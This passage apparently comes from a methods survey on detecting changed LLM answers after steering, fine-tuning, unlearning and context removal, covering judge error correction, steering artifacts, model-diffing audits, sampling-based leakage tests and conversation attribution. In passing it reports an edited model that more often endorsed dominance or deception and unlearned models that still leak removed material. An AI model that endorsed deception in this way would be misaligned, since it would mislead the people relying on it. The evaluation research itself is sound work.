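Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared judges with claim methods. They made four versions of each of 100 reference answers, with more planted errors in each version, and measured how well the scores followed that order with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is −1 if every step lowers the score. Tau ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 for six judges and from −0.94 to −0.96 for three claim methods. Llama 3.3 scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only extracted claims for a smaller model to check. These results favour claim methods, but the study included no harmless rewordings beyond the correct answer itself, and a method that ranks texts with many errors well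 may still miss one decisive change.

The exact-match claim method in Aksoy and colleagues' study did much worse. It scored a pair with a planted change higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the changes had no effect. How a method matches claims may therefore matter more than whether it uses them.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested which probability-based measurements predict that a correct answer will become wrong after a model update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Log-probability drops and KL divergence helped more often on harder maths and programming. No measurement was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain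 because some tests had as few as ten answers that went from correct to wrong.

Wastl and colleagues tested embeddings, language models with prompts, and encoders trained for the task, but the task was to mark differing words, not to decide whether an answer had changed. Until someone runs the full comparison, researchers will have to test the candidate methods on their own responses.

### Correcting a measured rate

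Once researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct the share of pairs it reports. Let π be the true share of changed answers, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. The reported share is then

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, in the same way. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 reports 12% of pairs, the estimate is

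(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.0875, or 8.75%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires s to be larger than f, since otherwise the detector is no better than guessing. The formula can also give a negative estimate. If the detector had reported 4% of pairs, the estimate would be −1.25%, which suggests a true rate near zero.

All three inputs are estimates with their own errors. If the samples are independent, the variance of the result is approximately

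[Var(p) + π² Var(s) + (1 − π)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²

When π is small, uncertainty about the false alarm rate f matters far more than uncertainty about the sensitivity s. Here is the effect for 1,000 tested pairs, with different numbers of labelled pairs used to measure s and f.

| Labelled pairs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changed, 100 unchanged | 2.8 points | 3.2% to 14.3% |
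| 400 changed, 100 unchanged | 2.8 points | 3.3% to 14.2% |
| 100 changed, 400 unchanged | 1.8 points | 5.2% to 12.3% |

If real changes are rare, extra labels should go mostly to unchanged pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide labels between changed and unchanged pairs to shorten the confidence interval.

The quantity s − f is called *Youden's J*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The variance grows with 1/J², so reducing J from 0.8 to 0.2 would make the standard error four times as large if the other terms stayed the same.

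When several pairs come from the same prompt, a bootstrap is safer than the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether points from two reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones correctly. To get an interval, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates and repeating the correction. They had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

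That assumption is the main weakness of testing with planted changes. If the detector catches 85% of planted reversals but only 60% of the subtler changes that an intervention causes, the true rate in the example is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 12.7%. The error rates and the reported rate must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor shopping and booking conversations, measured sensitivity by type of error, while the judges' reported rate counted single turns, so its corrected figures are only rough illustrations. In one batch the judge reported no errors, which can mean either that there were none or that it missed them all, and only human labels can show which.

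If a detector's error rates differ between conditions, it can report an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the answer differs in 5% of comparisons between two baseline runs and in 5% of comparisons between a baseline run and a steered run, so steering has no effect. But steering also rewords the memos, which raises the detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

| Pairs compared | Reported | Corrected with f = 0.05 | Corrected with own f |
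|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and repeat | 9.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Baseline and steered | 13.75% | 10.9% | 5.0% |

With a shared correction, steering seems to have doubled the rate of changed answers. Fiedler found a worse case in real data, where judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

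The remedy is to have people label a random sample of pairs from each condition. Those labels also allow a simpler correction, a basic form of the method that was most stable in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the rate of changes that people found in the sample, then adds the detector's rate on all pairs minus its rate on the sample. If people find changes in 9% of the sample, and the detector flags 13% of the sample and 12% of all pairs, the estimate is 9 + (12 − 13), or 8%. This correction needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and false alarm rate, and a poor detector makes the result less precise without biasing it.

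## Measuring steering, fine-tuning, unlearning and context removal

Repeat runs and harmless paraphrases show how often the answer changes without an intervention, so they help with all four. But each intervention can also mislead a detector in its own way. Steering can damage the text, fine-tuning can alter the style of every response, unlearning can make an answer rare without removing it, and deleting context also shortens the prompt. The table gives the extra control each one needs, a suitable detector and the most likely mistake.

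| Intervention | Extra control | Detector | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | random vectors of the same length | verdicts from open-ended responses, with incoherent ones kept separate | counting broken text as a changed answer |
| Fine-tuning and knowledge editing | the same procedure with unrelated examples or facts | verdicts compared prompt by prompt, plus a search for recurring differences | missing a rare reversal |
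| Unlearning | a model that never saw the data | many sampled answers to questions about the removed material | mistaking a less likely answer for a removed one |
| Context removal | replacement text of the same length | verdicts after removing single sources and groups of sources | dismissing a source because another one repeats it |

### Steering can break the text

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much quality a model loses when steering works. They tested Auto Steer, a tool that turns a description such as "be funny" into changes to a model's activations. Two Llama models wrote out their reasoning and then answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions under 14 such descriptions. A judge model scored each response out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and, separately, for coherence.

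| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, description in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, description in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer had the larger effect on behaviour, but it reduced accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Some of this loss came from responses without a properly marked answer, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level expected from guessing on four-option questions.

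A study of changed answers has to separate these cases. Here are invented counts for 100 release memos in each condition.

| Condition | Release | Hold | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Steered towards caution | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Random vector of the same length | 58 | 17 | 25 |

Steering removed 30 recommendations to release but added only five recommendations to hold. The random vector broke as many memos as steering did, so the breakage has nothing to do with caution. Among the usable memos, 33% advise holding under steering and 23% under the random vector, but with 75 memos in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Steering may also break one kind of memo more often than another, so it is best to report all three columns.

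The same judge must score coherence in every condition. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) had two judge models score steered texts from 72 set-ups. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, but one judge's scores averaged 0.40 and the other's 0.22. A cut-off chosen for one judge would therefore give very different results with the other.

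### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

Researchers often test steering with multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how these tests can mislead. It uses NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, and builds steering vectors from prompts in which A means taboo, B means normal and C means expected. If a vector meant to favour "expected" makes C more likely, the model may be moving towards that meaning or only towards the letter C.

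Gao and colleagues kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters that stood for the two labels. They measured the change in the answer margin twice, once using the original assignment and once using the new one. They subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. The results are averages over four models and three pairs of labels.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
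|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, steering appears to succeed. In the last two rows, it moves the models away from the intended meaning but still favours the original letter. This problem doesn't occur in every case. On a set of moral judgements, the shift towards the meaning was larger under all five new assignments. On NormBank, a fuller test also varied the symbols and the order of the options, and one of the four models followed the meaning more than the letter.

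The letter effect depended mostly on where the researchers recorded the activations. Vectors taken just before the answer, after the model had read the options, had an effect of 0.218 on the difference in probability between the two letters, compared with 0.004 for vectors taken at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared. Averaging vectors built under all six letter assignments also reduced letter-following in every model. Anyone testing steering with multiple choice should at least reassign the letters and check that the effect follows the meaning of the options rather than their letters.

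The same study shows why the amount of change is a poor measure of steering. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that most affected the choice of letter, and compared it with random vectors confined to the same few directions. The random vectors changed the option probabilities almost as much overall (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.091, compared with 0.103), so a detector that measured only the size of the change would hardly have distinguished the two. But the random vectors' average shift towards the original letter was only 0.009, compared with 0.207.

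### Multiple-choice and open-ended results can disagree

Reassigning the letters still doesn't show what happens in a long response. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in practice has to work across a whole response, not just on one answer token. Gao and colleagues therefore applied published steering vectors for three behaviours to two Llama-2 models and collected 918 open-ended responses. Three judge models scored each response from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers used the median score. On a sample of 180 responses, these medians correlated strongly with human scores (0.93).

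| Behaviour | Model size | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in open-ended score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

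The two columns use different scales, so only their directions can be compared. The directions clearly agree in only one of the six rows. The open-ended test used twice the steering strength of the multiple-choice test, so weak steering doesn't explain the lack of effect on refusal. One judge found no change in refusal, so perhaps the requests gave the models little reason to refuse.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues had already described a similar failure in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). They steered a model to accept changes to its own programming, then asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes" when the prompt listed two options, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

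Another of their examples shows that a single open-ended response can hide the effect of steering. They steered a model towards short-term thinking and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. Its response preferred "the latter", but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that position, so another sample could easily have chosen the car now. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely tokens. Sampling several responses per prompt and extracting the choice from each would have revealed the effect.

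### An audit for unexpected differences

Researchers who steer a model usually know which behaviour they want to change. With fine-tuning and knowledge editing, the greater worry is often a side effect that nobody thought to test for. Pope and colleagues built an audit that proposes differences between two models and then tests them:

1. Group the prompts by subject. Persona, a collection of statements that a model might agree with, has 135 ready-made categories. The researchers used embeddings to sort two other collections into groups: BOLD, which contains unfinished Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.
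2. Have both models respond to the same prompts, in at most 112 tokens.
3. Set aside some of the prompts with all their responses. From the others, show GPT-5 about 20 responses by each model and ask it to describe how they differ.
4. Show a second language model, the *discriminator*, this description and one of the held-out responses, without revealing which model wrote it. The discriminator scores from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the first model.
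5. Calculate the AUROC of these scores and test whether it is above 0.5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the descriptions for that collection.

A description that passes is called a *validated difference*. To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone interested in acquiring power. In every run, at least one validated difference matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. On average, 65% of the groups produced a match.

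They then audited three real interventions. The table shows the average number of validated differences over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Reasoning distillation means training one model on another's written reasoning. In this case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Before distillation, the Llama model often drifted off topic or told stories as if it were a person. Afterwards, it analysed the prompt, described itself as an AI and rejected harm and deception more consistently.

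A yes-or-no test would have missed some of these changes. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreement changed by only 0.04, but the description of the difference had an AUROC of 0.90. The distilled model had started to analyse the statements step by step instead of bluntly endorsing or rejecting them.

The contrast was even greater for knowledge editing. Pope and colleagues used a method called ROME to change ten facts in another Llama model. One edit changed the city where Abel Seyler last lived to Tirana, Albania. Across the 135 Persona categories, the probability of answering "Yes" changed by an average of 0.015. In longer responses, however, the edited model turned entertainers into political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. It also answered personal questions with diagnostic labels and questionnaires, and more often endorsed dominance or deception.

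The references to Albania suggest that the edited facts spread into other subjects. The questionnaires may come from the question format of the edits, as Pope and colleagues suggest, or from ROME itself. Editing ten unrelated facts in the same way would help distinguish between these two explanations.

A difference counts as validated if it helps tell the models apart, though some of its details may be wrong and it may have nothing to do with the answer. If a fine-tuned model always used bullet points in its release memos, the audit could report a strong difference even if every recommendation stayed the same. The audit costs only about nine cents per description, so it is a good way to choose what to test next, but finding out whether the answers changed still requires comparing verdicts.

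### Why the audit can miss a rare reversal

Suppose fine-tuning reverses the recommendation in a share r of memos and leaves the rest alone. In the best case, the discriminator gives every reversed memo a more extreme score than any other memo. Its scores for the other memos are no better than chance, so

AUROC = r × 1 + (1 − r) × ½ = ½ + r/2

If 1% of memos are reversed, the AUROC is 0.505. Pope and colleagues used 400 scores per description for unlearning, more than for the other interventions. They calculate that with that many scores, an AUROC must reach about 0.60 to pass the strictest threshold, which corresponds to reversing 20% of memos. The correction becomes more lenient when several descriptions pass, but the lowest AUROC that passed for unlearning was about 0.57, which still corresponds to reversing 14% of memos.

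The reversal might not reach this test. If it occurs in 1% of memos, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it (1 − 0.99²⁰). GPT-5 would also have to identify the reversal in that one memo as the important difference. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can miss rare failures.

### Simple methods of comparing models

Comparing the two models' responses to each prompt makes rare differences easier to find. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method of this kind. A language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a clustering program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in one sentence. They compared this with a method that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. That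 method looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

Both methods proposed differences based on responses to 1,000 real user prompts. A judge model then checked each difference on 500 new prompts. A difference's *frequency* was the share of response pairs in which one response showed the behaviour more strongly, and its *accuracy* was how often that response came from the predicted model.

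The first test used a model trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. This difference had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%. Combining the two figures into one score would have hidden how reliable the difference was. A common combined score subtracts the share of pairs that go the wrong way from the share that go the right way, which gives 3.4% here. A vague difference that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would get the same score.

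In the second test, a model trained to assume that its user was female never expressed this assumption in its responses to the prompts, and neither method found it. Both instead reported that the model's responses were shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken. These are real side effects, but almost any fine-tuning might cause them, so a study needs a control model with the same amount of training on unrelated examples.

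The third test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens with the largest KL divergence and found mostly formatting.

The two main methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The simple one gave more general descriptions and needs no autoencoder, so it seems the better starting point for most studies. But the evaluation covered only the differences that the methods reported, so it doesn't show how many they missed. Clustering can also discard a reversal that occurs only once. To measure changed answers, it is better to count the pairs with different verdicts before grouping them, and to use the groups only to explain the results.

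### Changed answers and removed knowledge

The unlearning audit by Pope and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had modified to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from the Persona prompts passed, so the audit found no sign of a broad change in the values or personality the model expressed. On BOLD, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed. The modified model more often left blanks, gave vague completions or assigned people the wrong roles, but none of these descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

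This side effect was small, with an average AUROC of 0.59. The number of validated differences depended heavily on the discriminator. One discriminator validated about ten across all three collections, while two others validated only about one and about two. The audit also doesn't show whether the model had forgotten Harry Potter, because the prompts were about other subjects.

To test whether unlearning worked, researchers have to ask about the removed material more than once. A model that used to name a character's school may now reply "I don't know" but still give the name in some of its responses. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning studies for relying on greedy decoding. It also criticises an earlier study that sampled several responses but averaged the leakage over them, because somebody trying to recover the information could keep asking. *Leak@k* tests unlearned models with sampling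 and concludes that they have not forgotten the material.

If each response has a chance p of containing the removed answer, the chance that at least one of k responses contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can also guess the right answer, especially when the answer is a small number or a common name, so the comparison should include a model that never saw the data.

| Model | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
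|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Never saw the data | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An answer that appears in one response out of 50 looks forgotten under greedy decoding, but it has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sampled responses. If a guess is right 1% of the time, guessing alone gives a 63% chance, so a single appearance is weak evidence that the knowledge remained. Sampling also can't prove that an answer is gone, because if it never appears in 100 responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

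The probabilities of single tokens can provide stronger evidence. The chance of a whole answer is

P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Unlearning may lower only the probability of an answer's first token. *Leak@k* gives an example in which the answer begins "13 years". Once the model had sampled "1", it assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed. A researcher can supply the first token and compare the probability of the rest of the answer in the unlearned model and in a model that was not trained on the data. If the probability is much higher in the unlearned model, that model probably still has the information.

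Retraining is expensive, so this control is realistic mainly for small models. Researchers can substitute for it more cheaply by using a similar model from before the information became public, or by teaching the model invented facts and then trying to remove them. With invented facts, they can measure the rate of correct guesses directly by asking the model the same questions before teaching it the facts.

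### Lost information and a shorter prompt

Deleting a passage removes its information, but it also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. It may leave a sentence such as "as the report above explains" with nothing to refer to. Three variants of the original prompt help to separate these effects:

| Version | What stays the same | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Passage deleted | the other text | lost information, shorter input or broken references |
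| Irrelevant text of the same length in its place | length and position | lost information, or distraction by the new text |
| Passage paraphrased | length and information | sensitivity to wording |

If the answer changes after deletion and after replacement, but not after paraphrasing, the removed information probably affected the answer. If it changes only after deletion, the shorter or unnatural prompt is a more likely cause. The model might comment on replacement text that is out of place, such as a page about cooking in the middle of a software report. Text from another software report, with nothing about the open defects, would be less conspicuous.

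The reverse test uses a summary to shorten the text while keeping the relevant facts. The summaries in Tannenbaum's study of context removal served this purpose, although they could also leave out something the user needed.

*Do LLMs Benefit from Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared full conversations with versions that kept the user's messages but removed all of the assistant's earlier responses. This preserves any facts the user supplied. But if the user then writes "make the second option cheaper", the assistant's options are missing, so we should expect a different answer.

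### Sources that repeat each other

Removing one source at a time can also make it look as if nothing in the prompt matters. Suppose two test reports, A and B, affect whether the release memo recommends release. In one case, either report is enough to show that the defects are minor. In the other, each report covers one defect, and the model recommends release only if it has both.

| Reports in the prompt | "Release" if either is enough | "Release" if both are needed |
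|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 90% |
| A only | 90% | 20% |
| B only | 90% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

Removing both reports lowers the rate by 70 points, whether either report is enough on its own or both are needed. If either is enough, removing only one has no effect, so both seem irrelevant. If both are needed, removing only one lowers the rate by 70 points, so the two separate effects add up to 140 points.

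One solution is the *Shapley value*, a standard method for dividing credit. It averages the effect of adding a source over every possible order. In both cases, each report gets ½ × 70 + ½ × 0 = 35 points, so the credit adds up to the correct total. But because the result is the same in both cases, a researcher still needs the four rates in the table to tell whether the reports duplicate or complete each other.

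ContextCite's random deletions can handle two copies of a fact, but they work less well with more. Each one removes all k copies with probability (½)ᵏ, or about once in 32 deletions for five copies.

Removing each pair of 20 documents in turn would take 190 runs and would still miss a fact that appears in three of them. A more practical method is to start with the claims that support the answer, find every passage that states each claim, and remove those passages together. Running the model with only one of the passages then shows whether that passage is enough by itself. If removing every copy doesn't change the answer, the model may know the fact from training, or the fact may not have mattered.

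### Tracing an answer through a conversation

In a long conversation, the model itself often writes the extra copy of a claim. For example, a user says a defect is minor, the model repeats this in a summary, and the final memo relies on the summary. Deleting the user's message then doesn't change the memo, even though the claim came from that message.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's customer service agent tells a customer, near the end of a conversation, that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim depends on an earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which it had looked up with a user ID from much earlier. An ordinary attribution method gave its highest score to the message just before the claim, but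 that message confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance.

Tang and colleagues call this failure *provenance collapse*: the original source gets a low score because a later message has absorbed its content. Their method, Tokengeist, works backwards from the claim:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, using any existing attribution method. Each message gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
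2. Select the three messages with the highest scores.
3. Stop at messages from the user or the system instructions, because these are original sources.
4. For a result from a tool, such as a database, go to the message in which the agent requested it and look for the sources of that request.
5. For any other message by the agent, repeat the procedure on the whole message, up to eight steps back.
6. At each message, keep only the links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one.

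Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, with chains of up to 17 steps. Across four models, ordinary attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. The exact figures depend partly on the language models that produced the reference chains, though the researchers checked a sample of them. But the improvement is large and occurred with every attribution method they tried.

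Tokengeist analyzes a finished conversation without testing whether removing a particular message would change the answer, so a high score identifies a source worth testing but doesn't measure its effect. It can also trace a conversation written by a model whose internals are inaccessible, but then the scores come from a different model run on the transcript.

Researchers can do that test in two ways. If they delete the customer's health reason but keep all the later messages, they measure only its direct effect on the final claim. This will probably be close to zero, because the agent's decision about eligibility is still there. If they delete the reason and have the agent regenerate every later message, they measure its total effect, including its effect through that decision.

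The second test is usually the right one for deciding whether a source changed the answer. It takes more computation and is noisier, since every rewritten message can vary by chance and the agent may request different records. Researchers therefore need repeat runs that restart from the same point with the health reason still in place. Every run, including the test itself, should start from the same saved copy of the airline's database, so that a booking cancelled in one run is still active in the next.
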